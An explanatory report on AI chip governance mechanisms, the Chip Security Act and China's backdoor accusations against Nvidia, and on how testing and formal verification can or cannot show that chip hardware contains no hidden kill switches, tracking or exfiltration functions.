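# Verifying that AI chip governance hardware contains no hidden capabilities

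## Governance mechanisms on AI chips and what could be hidden in them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed for the arithmetic of training and running large AI models. Developers train the largest models on clusters of many thousands of these chips. Governments have come to see chips as a practical way to regulate AI because only a few companies design and manufacture the most capable ones, and because chips, unlike data or algorithms, cannot be copied over the internet. The United States already limits where companies may export them, but smugglers have moved some to restricted destinations.

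Researchers and legislators have proposed building part of the regulation into the product. A governance mechanism is a function in an AI chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs on a device's internal processors) or its enclosure that reports on or restricts how the owner uses the chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, extend the idea to network cards and switches, and point out that some mechanisms need only a firmware update, not new hardware. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such tools can, "given trusted hardware", produce trustworthy statements about "who is running what, where, and how much". That condition is a problem for buyers. A foreign government may be willing to accept the location check or licence described in the contract, but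 it will still want to know whether the chip contains a hidden capability, meaning a function in the delivered product that the maker did not declare.

### Location, metering and licences

The mechanisms below all depend on digital signatures. A signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a specific message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot in practice forge a signature for a different one.

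One mechanism checks a chip's location. In the scheme described by O'Gara and colleagues, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs its reply with a private key unique to it, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the challenge was sent must come from within 150 kilometres. Using several servers in different places narrows the position down. The estimate is still rough because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a slow reply reveals little about where the chip is. If the server converts delay into distance using the speed of ordinary internet traffic, an owner with a private cable can also make a chip look nearer than it is.

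Some form of location reporting is already in commercial use. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 30 November 2026 that it will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia had introduced the service in 2025 as an optional product. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US export audits, and it covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time of the announcement.

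Metering means counting the work a chip does. Accelerators already contain performance counters, which record clock cycles, arithmetic operations and traffic to memory or other chips to help engineers find bottlenecks. The user can reset these counters, so a regulator cannot rely on them. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that the user cannot reset, together with monotonic counters, which can only increase and keep their value when power is lost. The chip would sign the totals. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Signed totals from every chip in a cluster would let an outsider check such a report without seeing the model. Some proposed meters are also meant to detect whether a job is AI training from the pattern of traffic between chips.

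A licence restricts a chip's use as well as reporting it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licensing scheme that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file that a regulator signs. It names one chip, carries a serial number so that the owner cannot use it twice, and allows a fixed amount of work. The paper's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the allowance runs out, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

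Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the check from firmware into the circuitry, arguing that a skilled attacker with physical access could defeat a firmware check at a single point. Thousands of small "security blocks" would sit among the chip's ordinary logic, each controlling a minor but essential operation, such as an addition or the routing of a data packet. A block starts with an allowance of zero operations each time the chip powers on. It generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number meant for one use, which the owner sends to the authorising body. That body signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit, raises its allowance, subtracts one for each operation it lets through, and stops the operation when the allowance reaches zero.

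Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up roughly half a per cent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. That small share helps a regulator keep costs down, but it could worry a buyer who suspects a hidden block. A single rogue block would take up one two-millionth of the chip, and it could be enough to spoil the chip's computation, since a fault in any working part does so.

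### Where these functions sit in an accelerator

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of processor that most AI developers use, and it contains several small computers that manage the large one. Nvidia has published little about them. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how they are arranged by modifying the open parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepting messages between the driver and the chip, and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents.

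The start-up sequence begins with the root of trust, the component that checks firmware signatures and attests to the chip's state. On boards that include it, a Microchip controller outside the GPU checks the first piece of firmware, and read-only code inside the GPU checks it again. That firmware runs on the Foundation Security Processor, which verifies the code for the GPU System Processor, a second processor that handles initialisation and allocates the GPU's resources. The driver on the host computer supplies the second processor's firmware at start-up; the chip does not store it permanently. A third processor, SEC2, protects the key that identifies the device, decrypts incoming commands and wipes memory. Copy engines move data in and out.

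Data can leave the GPU over PCIe to the server's main processor, over NVLink to neighbouring GPUs, or through the server's baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use for remote maintenance. A governance mechanism would use components the GPU already has. A firmware licence would run on one of the management processors, a location reply would need the device's signing key, and a meter would need access to the counters.

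Attestation is a signed report from the chip to an outside verifier, listing the firmware and settings the chip is running. Gu and colleagues trace how the H100 produces one. The factory burns a unique secret into the chip. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with an Nvidia server whether any has been revoked, and compares the reported hashes with a list of expected hashes fetched from Nvidia. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same dependence on the manufacturer's root of trust in the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia explains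 that in Fleet Intelligence, its own server compares the hashes and returns a pass or a fail.

Passing this check shows that the chip is genuine and runs the firmware Nvidia published, which is strong evidence that no thief or smuggler has tampered with the firmware. It can't rule out a hidden function that Nvidia put there itself, because the hashes would still match. The hashes also don't cover the chip's circuits.

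### From specification to firmware update

Many parties work on a chip, and at nearly every stage one of them could add a hidden capability. The first stage is the specification, a document that lists what the chip must do. The designer can hide a function here without any technical tricks, by giving its engineers the full specification and the public a shorter one that leaves the function out. The later stages will then faithfully implement a function the buyer doesn't know about.

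Engineers turn the specification into design source, usually called RTL, the human-readable code that describes the chip's logic. They write only part of it themselves and license finished blocks for common tasks from suppliers. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) places these suppliers first in the supply chain, before the design houses, the factories, and the firms that package and test the chips. Petrie sees this practice as convenient, since adding security blocks to a chip would be routine work. But a supplier could also deliver a block containing an extra function, which the designer would unknowingly pass on.

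Software converts the source into a layout, a geometric drawing of the chip built largely from ready-made logic gates called standard cells. The designer sends the layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips from customers' layouts. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) names three parties who could insert or alter cells at this point: the foundry, a rogue engineer inside it, and someone who intercepts the file on the way. A deliberate, concealed change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware trojan, and a field of research deals with detecting such changes.

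In the next stage, packaging, an assembly firm mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base, and could in principle substitute or add a part. So could whoever builds the circuit board, or a shipper with access to the crates. Reworking boards is an established trade. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for data-centre use.

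The next stage is firmware, which is controlled by whoever holds the signing key, the secret key that approves new versions. Secure boot, the start-up check described above, blocks firmware that this key has not signed. Petrie's 2024 paper considers two ways around the check: an outsider steals the key, or an employee of the chip maker slips a back door into a version that the company then signs. A third way is for a government with authority over the company to order it to sign such a version. Firmware is also the only stage that never ends, because updates can keep changing it. Makers add rollback protection, a counter that stops a chip from loading versions older than a set minimum, so that attackers cannot return to a version with known security flaws. But this means a buyer who has examined one version may be unable to return to it after an update raises the counter.

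The number of chips affected depends on the stage at which a hidden capability is added. A change to the design or to the factory's masks normally ends up in every chip of the series, so an inspector who takes a few apart has a chance of finding it. A shipper can alter the chips in a single crate. Signed firmware can be sent to every chip but take effect only on those with particular identity numbers.

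*CIPHR* (2026) adopts what it calls a zero-trust model, in which any party in the supply chain could be compromised, but it aims to protect the design, and so the designer's interests. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* likewise starts from a design house that has to rely on someone else's factory. The buyer of a governed chip, however, has most reason to suspect the designer or the designer's government. A designer who distrusts the foundry can at least compare the finished chip with its own layout, but a buyer can do so only if the designer supplies the layout, and must then determine whether the layout itself contains hidden capabilities.

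### What a hidden function would need

Buyers worry mainly about three capabilities, and these do not need the same things in order to work.

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. It needs a trigger, the input or condition that activates a dormant function. The most obvious trigger is a command over the network, which would work poorly for chips in a shielded building with no connection. Petrie's 2025 design avoids this problem by halting chips when permission fails to arrive. A hidden switch could do the same, or it could activate on a date, after a number of operations or on a rare pattern in the data, so cutting the network cable is only a partial defence. The declared hardware might even include the means of destroying the chip. O'Gara and colleagues discuss tamper protections that would blow fuses or erase the key a chip needs to start. On a chip with these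 protections, only a second trigger would have to be hidden.

An exfiltration path is a route by which data leaves the chip without the owner's knowledge. It requires access to the data and a way to send it out. A meter that inspects the GPU's memory to classify the workload can read the model, whereas one that reads only a clock-cycle counter has access to little worth leaking. Even a data centre with no internet connection has an outgoing route if somebody must carry licence requests out of it. Petrie puts the nonces in each request at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that they may raise concerns about exfiltration, especially at isolated sites. The concern is sound, because nobody can distinguish a random number from well-encrypted data by looking at it. Cryptographers call a secret message hidden inside an ordinary-looking permitted one a subliminal channel. How much it matters depends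 on the rate. Ten kilobytes can hold about three hundred 256-bit encryption keys, but sending a one-terabyte model at two requests a day would take more than 100,000 years.

Tracking needs less than the other hidden capabilities. If the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, anyone who receives the reply directly can time it to limit how far away the chip could be, without a satellite receiver or other extra part. Nvidia states that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, which can be true even of a chip that a server can locate by timing. Owners have a remedy that they lack in the other cases, which is to keep the chip off the network or delay every reply. A delay of 50 milliseconds adds 7,500 kilometres to the radius of the area where the chip could be.

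### Flaws, misuse and the word "only"

A chip can leak information or stop working without any hidden capability. Gu and colleagues studied the H100's confidential mode, which is supposed to protect a customer's work from whoever operates the server. They found that the driver and the GPU encrypt the contents of their commands but leave most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable in shared memory. An operator could follow the progress of each call and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some calls. The duration of large memory transfers also reveals something about their size. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. Nothing in the findings suggests that anyone planted these leaks, which look like the result of adding new protection to old interfaces.

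A hidden capability differs from a flaw in being deliberate, and an inspector cannot tell from the circuit whether it was. A maker that wanted a back door would have good reason to disguise it as an ordinary mistake. The harm to the owner's data is the same either way, but a buyer would patch a flaw and would stop dealing with a maker that had planted a back door.

Misuse of a declared function is a separate problem. Petrie (2024) notes that regulators could withhold licences broadly if someone discovered very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system. The same regulators could withhold them during a trade dispute, and the owner's chips would stop working as if they contained a secret kill switch. The usual precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s. Its provision for government access to voice messages was public, and partly for that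 reason the chip never came into wide use. Inspecting the hardware cannot prevent this kind of misuse, because the hardware is working as described. Dividing control over the function helps. Petrie suggests that several independent parties should have to sign each licence, and the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal also provides for joint control.

A buyer would like to see it established that the chip does only what is declared, with no hidden capabilities. A tester can check that the chip does everything declared by working through the list, confirming for example that a valid licence unlocks the chip and that a forged or used one does not. But the tester has no list of everything the delivered chip can do, so there is no similar way to confirm that it does nothing else. Finding one undeclared behaviour would disprove the buyer's claim, but however many tests find nothing,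 an untried input could still trigger one.

The claim also has no content until *D* is complete. If the declaration mentions only "management functions", almost anything qualifies. If it is precise but omits test modes and maintenance commands, an inspector will find hundreds of undeclared functions, nearly all of them harmless, and have no way to identify a harmful one. The H100 gives an idea of the scale. Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte window through which the host computer addresses the GPU's control registers, which took about four million reads. In confidential mode, 1,042 positions still returned a nonzero value. No public document explains what each of them does, and the researchers asked Nvidia to explain them.

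A usable declaration would have to cover those registers, every internal processor and its firmware, every condition under which the chip halts, the format, size and timing of everything it sends out, and who holds each key. It would also need revising with every update. Fleet Intelligence meets some of these requirements. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that customers install on their servers, describes it as read-only, and lets them write sample output to a local file to see what it collects. But that program runs on the host computer and gets its readings from lower-level firmware, most of which remains closed.

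## Claims and denials about Nvidia's chips

The suspicion that Nvidia's chips contain hidden capabilities became a public dispute in 2025, starting with a bill in the US Congress. On 15 May, Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to protect advanced chips against smuggling. The official record, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists eight sponsors, four from each party.

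The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The draft published by Rep. Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines this as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which is broad enough to cover a new circuit, a firmware update or a physical lock. The sponsors also promised buyers a benefit, reasoning that if exporters could detect smuggling, Washington could loosen its other controls and let partner countries have larger shipments with less paperwork.

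### The summons over the H20

Eleven weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way into a system. The H20 is a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits. As Tang reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025), the Trump administration had blocked sales of the H20 to China in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons. Nvidia expected to sell hundreds of thousands more.

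In a statement translated by heise in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025), the regulator said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and because American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was "mature". The regulator cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, and told Nvidia to explain the risk and hand over "relevant documents", which it did not list.

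Neither ground is evidence about the H20. The lawmakers' bill had not advanced since its introduction, and it could not have shaped a chip that was already on sale before the April block. As for the experts' claims, a company may be able to build a remote shut-off without having built one. The regulator did not name the experts, and heise questioned who they were and knew of no confirmation of their supposed revelations. The translated statement also does not identify a firmware version, a circuit or a test result, any of which would have given engineers elsewhere something to reproduce.

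The demand for documents was more promising, because the regulator could have learned a good deal by asking for the firmware of every internal processor, a list of the conditions under which the chip halts, and the names of everyone who can sign an update. Huawei set a precedent for opening a supplier's products to a suspicious government when it let British inspectors examine its source code.

Nvidia's business in China has since shrunk. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although sales of less advanced chips there had brought in $2.4 billion the previous quarter. These figures cannot show how much the accusation mattered, because US export limits were holding down the same sales.

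### Nvidia's reply and the Clipper chip

An Nvidia spokesperson responded to the summons at once, telling the Associated Press that the company's chips have no back doors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". This denial covers remote shutdown but not tracking, the regulator's other complaint, because someone could track a chip by timing its replies without accessing or controlling it.

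Nvidia followed with a fuller denial in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In that post, the company claims that its GPUs have no kill switches or back doors, and that they should not have any. Almost all the argument is for the second claim. On the first, Nvidia describes how product security ought to work, with internal testing and "independent validation", but it doesn't name a validator or cite a report.

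The policy argument is that a built-in control is a single point of failure, because anyone who steals the secret behind it or finds a flaw in it gains the power that the designers meant for the government. Nvidia notes that governments and industry rushed to repair Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that researchers had found in widely used processors, and objects that a mandatory kill switch would mean installing a weakness on purpose.

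Its historical example is the Clipper chip, from 1993. Each chip held its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the call's key encrypted under the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves, rebuild the chip's key and decrypt the call. To stop users from omitting the field, the receiving chip would not work unless the field's checksum, a number computed from its contents, was correct.

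The checksum was only 16 bits long. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. The two callers would then have strong encryption that the government could not decrypt. Nvidia writes, fairly, that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. But this flaw, the best known, let users escape surveillance and did not expose them to strangers. The episode gives designers of governance mechanisms as much reason to worry about evasion as about back doors.

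The comparison with the Clipper chip fits some mechanisms better than others. A switch that disables chips on command creates a secret that a thief could use to shut down other people's data centres. A location check is much less dangerous, because someone who extracted a chip's signing key could use it to fake the chip's location, but not to read the owner's model or stop the owner's work. An on-site audit creates no secret. The Clipper chip's access system was also public, so its failure is not evidence either way about whether the H20 contains a concealed one.

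Nvidia does accept some remote functions. In response to people who compare a GPU kill switch to the "find my phone" feature, it writes that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". On this view, the owner's consent is what matters, and Nvidia soon offered a tracking product that depended on that consent.

### Fleet Intelligence, from option to requirement

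Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026, for free. Customers install a small program on each server. It gathers readings from the host computer, the network, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between the GPUs, and streams them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can track power use, temperature, utilisation and errors across all their sites. Nvidia also collects what it calls anonymous signals about faults from every installation, and plans to use them to predict failures.

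The agent's code is public, so a customer can check which readings it sends to Nvidia, but has to trust Nvidia about what happens to them on its servers. The readings contain none of the customer's data, but a record of utilisation, power and traffic between chips shows when a large job started, how many GPUs it used and when it ended.

Fleet Intelligence's attestation check compares the GPU's firmware with Nvidia's own reference values, daily or whenever the customer asks. It covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Nvidia supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H20, for monitoring only. The H100 can produce an attestation report, but Fleet Intelligence does not use it. So the service does not even check the firmware of the H20, the chip at the centre of the dispute.

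In the May announcement, Nvidia presented the service as a way to find hot spots, failing parts and idle machines. Customers could sort their servers by physical location, but Nvidia did not mention export control. By the end of November, when Nvidia made the service compulsory for foreign neoclouds, it was describing the service as a tool against smuggling. Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (2026) explains that the records go to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the location check combines server readings with communication delays.

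In the meantime, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

None of this amounts to a hidden capability, because customers know about the program, install it themselves and can read its code. But for a neocloud in Malaysia it is no longer an "optional" feature "controlled by the user", which was the test Nvidia set in its own post. The change took about six months and needed no new hardware. A buyer who examined the chip and the agent in May would have found nothing wrong, and would still have been surprised in November. A declaration gives no protection against such a change if it covers what a device collects but not who may see the data and for what purpose.

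### The bill in 2026

The Chip Security Act changed considerably in its first year. A July 2025 draft, published among the House Rules Committee's amendments, already gave examples of acceptable mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and certifications by an American company. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

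Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared this version with the original. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training but quotes the relevant clauses at length. The new text lists about four kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits and location checks by timed signals. The Commerce Department chooses among them, and one is enough. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) likewise gives audits, location trackers and "legal attestations" as examples. A legal attestation is presumably a formal declaration by a company, unrelated to the signed report that a chip produces.

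The committee also lengthened the deadlines, which run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce completes its study of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce imposes the enhanced mechanisms | required | optional |

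If Commerce decides to impose enhanced mechanisms, it has up to two more years after completing the study, so the stronger requirements might not arrive until four years after enactment. Rehman guesses that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, caused the delays. Rehman also complains that the audits are "periodic" and need not be random or at short notice, which would give smugglers time to move chips before an inspection.

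A foreign buyer can't tell from the law itself whether a chip contains a new function, because that depends on a rule that Commerce has yet to write. Commerce could satisfy the first stage with audits alone, in which case the law would add nothing to the chip that anyone would need to inspect. The second stage is even harder to assess in advance, because the enhanced mechanisms will come out of a study that has not begun.

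The feasibility of tracking has become less controversial. On 12 November 2026 Newsroom America summarised a report by *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, that its tracking requirements were technically doable, even as the industry opposed the bill. This is a second-hand account of a private conversation, but it fits with what Nvidia did in public less than three weeks later. It also supports part of the Chinese regulator's 2025 claim, that tracking technology was mature. It doesn't show whether the H20 contained any such technology, and it has no bearing on the claim about remote shutdown.

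Huizenga had meanwhile offered the chip security provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to attach these provisions and two other export-control measures to the bill, and that Beijing denounced all three. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chip-making machines.

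Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. His support removed the last obstacle to including them in the bill. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include all three measures but had not released the final text. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act portion instructs Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. That provision is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century.

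### Arguments over a mandate

Supporters can cite Nvidia's own chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled, as Mollman reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. If both statements are true, the existing rules are not enough to stop smuggling even when the manufacturer obeys them. FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorses the bill because of the same problem in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), and argues that technical measures would make the existing controls more effective. The cost to private companies appears modest, since the Congressional Budget Office put it below its threshold for expensive mandates.

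Honest buyers might gain too. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He said in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) that his firm would gladly install the software if it helped customers get their chips approved. The bill's sponsors had this bargain in mind in 2025. But Rudometkin also called the new compliance measures "another hurdle" and worried that US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", so the bargain is attractive only if approvals do become easier.

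A public mandate also has an advantage over a private arrangement like Fleet Intelligence, whose terms Nvidia can change with a press release. Commerce would have to write a rule that buyers could read and, in principle, compare with the product. The size of this advantage depends on how detailed the rule is.

Nvidia counters that built-in controls weaken security and would damage trust in American technology. The security argument has little force against the milder options, as the comparison with Clipper suggests. The argument about trust is harder to answer. Before the bill had even reached a committee vote, the Chinese regulator cited its proposal to put trackers in future chips as a reason to suspect a chip that already existed. Legislators add to this suspicion when they describe the bill loosely. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports it, said that "any chip that leaves the United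 States should be tagged", although the bill would let Commerce rely on inventories and leave the chips unchanged.

However, dropping the bill would probably not restore trust. The regulator also cited Nvidia's ability to build such functions, which Nvidia will keep whatever Congress does. A government worried about what Nvidia could do, or what the US government might secretly order it to do, has no reason to be reassured by the absence of a law. It may even prefer a published requirement, which would at least give its engineers a description to test the chips against.

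### How much a denial is worth

A denial carries little information when a maker would probably issue it whether or not its chip had a back door. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a chip has one. If an innocent maker would always deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95 times in 100 because an admission would ruin its sales, the denial should lower the buyer's estimate only to about 4.8 per cent.

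The real figure for Nvidia may be somewhat better than that, since the company would risk lawsuits and lost customers if it were caught making a false statement. But that threat is weaker if a government has ordered both the back door and secrecy about it, which is the case that worries a foreign buyer. A sincere denial can also be wrong, because Nvidia knows what it meant to build but may not know what others in the supply chain have added.

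The accusation deserves the same scrutiny. A government that wants its companies to buy domestic chips has a reason to voice doubts about foreign ones even if it has found nothing wrong with them. The regulator complained just as H20 sales were about to resume. A genuine security review would be most urgent then, but a commercial obstacle would also be most useful, so the timing fits both explanations.

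Nvidia's position has changed with its circumstances. In 2025 it lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, an earlier chip measure proposed for the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks claimed at the December 2026 hearing that the company had spent $5 million on this lobbying. By then Nvidia was under congressional scrutiny over smuggled chips, and it was promoting its tracking software and expressing "confidence in Congress" to set export limits. Although these shifts are good evidence of what Nvidia wanted at each point, they don't help establish what its chips contain.

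Statements become more useful as they become more specific. "No kill switches" is a claim about every input the chip could receive. If Nvidia stated instead that an H20 with a given firmware version will keep computing for a year without any network connection, a buyer could test that by running one in a shielded room for a year. The test would rule out only one kind of kill switch, but it wouldn't require trusting Nvidia. The company has already made some checkable claims about the Fleet Intelligence agent, but it has not opened the H20 to the same kind of scrutiny.

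## What testing and mathematical proof can establish

A year-long test of an H20 chip in a shielded room would not show what the chip does in its second year or on inputs it never received during the test. The amount of untested behavior can be calculated, and for some small circuits a proof can cover all of it.

### Why testing cannot exhaust the triggers

The simplest trigger is a circuit that compares incoming data with a fixed, secret 64-bit value and stays idle until the two match. There are 2<sup>64</sup> possible values, about 18 billion billion, so trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Testing on a thousand chips in parallel would cut that to seven months, but the trigger's designer can cancel the gain by making the secret value ten bits longer. The comparison needs only a few hundred transistors, a negligible part of an AI chip.

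Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues call this kind of trigger a cheat code in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*. They contrast it with a time bomb, which goes off after a fixed number of uses without an outside signal. A time bomb with a 56-bit counter that advances 1.7 billion times a second would go off after about sixteen months, so a year of testing in the shielded room would miss it.

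If a chip gives the right answer on *T* randomly chosen inputs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it errs on fewer than about 3/*T* of all inputs. This bound is useful against accidental faults but much less useful against a trojan, because whoever planted the trojan will send the trigger on purpose, however rare it is among random inputs.

Testers can improve their chances of finding a hidden capability by targeting rare events, where a trigger is easier to conceal. *COVERT* (2026) applies this approach to off-the-shelf microprocessors, for which the buyer has neither the design nor a known clean copy for comparison. A language model writes test programs that push the processor into unusual internal states. The method activated a high proportion of the sample triggers, but it was evaluated on open-source processors. A buyer of a closed GPU would struggle even to measure how many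 of its rare states the tests had reached.

### Looking for idle logic in the design source

If the maker hands over the design source, the tester can search it for the trigger itself. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reviews several methods that look for dormant functions by finding logic that does nothing most of the time. One of them, unused circuit identification, runs the normal test suite and lists the parts of the circuit that never affected an output. Trojan designers can defeat it by ensuring that normal tests exercise the malicious logic without ever completing the trigger.

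FANCI, another of these tools, does not need a test suite. For each wire, it estimates how often a change in one input would change the result. In the 64-bit comparison above, any one bit matters only when the other 63 already match, which happens about once in nine billion billion cases. Ordinary logic seldom behaves like that. The user has to set the threshold for suspicion. According to *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), a low threshold can let trojans through and a high one flags many harmless gates. Trojan designers have also learned to spread a comparison over many clock cycles so that each step looks ordinary. FANCI misses these slower triggers, as does VeriTrust, a related tool that examines the states the tests never reached.

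Structural analysis gives a human reviewer a list of places to look and forces an attacker to build something more complicated, but an empty list is weak evidence that the design has no hidden capabilities.

### Proof by comparing a design with itself

Formal verification aims to show that a property holds for every possible input, without the 585 years of testing. It works like algebra. A pupil can show that (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) equals *a*² − *b*² for all numbers without trying any, and a program called a solver can similarly treat a circuit's inputs as symbols.

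Duque Antón and colleagues use a solver to look for trojans without having to find the trigger. The solver compares two identical copies of a circuit, each of which may start in any internal state. One copy might contain a trojan already armed by a sequence of inputs lasting years, while the same trojan is still dormant in the other. Both copies then receive the same inputs. If the solver proves that they always behave identically, an armed trojan cannot do anything that a dormant one doesn't. If the proof fails, the solver produces an example of the two copies diverging, which points to the malicious logic. A final check lists any registers that the inputs never influence, since a timer that starts at power-on could be hidden in them.

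The method needs neither a clean reference copy nor a specification. It detected every trojan with a multi-step trigger in the accelerator designs on Trust-Hub, a public collection of test cases. But it works only on circuits whose results do not depend on earlier inputs. These include encryption units and probably units that multiply numbers, but not licence counters, which must remember how much work the chip has done. Two copies with different allowances left should behave differently, so the solver would report a divergence whether or not the design contained a hidden halt as well as the declared ones. This limits the method's usefulness to a buyer, because the governance mechanism is the part that most needs checking.

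The comparison also misses a trigger contained in a single input, because both copies would receive it at the same time, misbehave in the same way and still agree. Duque Antón and colleagues leave that case to other methods, which they consider effective.

### Following a secret through a circuit

For circuits with memory, a verifier can try to prove something narrower. The property most useful to a buyer is non-interference, which means that a secret has no effect on a given output. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, give the standard definition. If *x* stands for the public inputs and *s* for the secret ones, the output *f* must satisfy

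*f*(*x*, *s*) = *f*(*x*, *s*′) for every *x*, *s* and *s*′.

In other words, changing only the secret never changes the output. For example, the secret might be the owner's model and the output might be a meter reading.

Information-flow tracking is a practical way to check where a secret can influence the signals in a chip design. Engineers add a marker bit to every signal, set the marker on the secret, and add logic that passes the marker along wherever the secret could have had an influence. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so if one input is secret and the other is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is. A rule that marks the output whenever either input is marked would raise a false alarm in this case. A precise rule also takes the public value into account, but needs more logic.

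Even precise rules can raise false alarms because they work one gate at a time. If a circuit feeds a secret bit and its opposite into an AND gate, the output is always 0, but it may still get a marker. The rules do not miss real effects, so if the output has no marker in a given run, the secret could not have affected it in that run.

The extra logic slows simulation. Fan and colleagues found that with a leading tool, a processor with 136,000 cells took about 144 times as long to simulate. Their own method applies precise rules only where crude ones cause problems. It cut the average slowdown from a factor of about 35 to 1.8 across six processors, all far smaller than a GPU.

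A verifier can give the marked design to a solver and try to prove that the marker never reaches the output. More often, engineers simulate the design and watch where the marker goes, which covers only the runs they simulate. The best-known check of a root of trust used simulation. In *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, Meza and Kastner (2023) examined part of OpenTitan, a root of trust with a public design. They tested the controller of the one-time-programmable memory that holds the device's keys, checking whether any information about one constant, a key that encrypts other secrets, left the controller.

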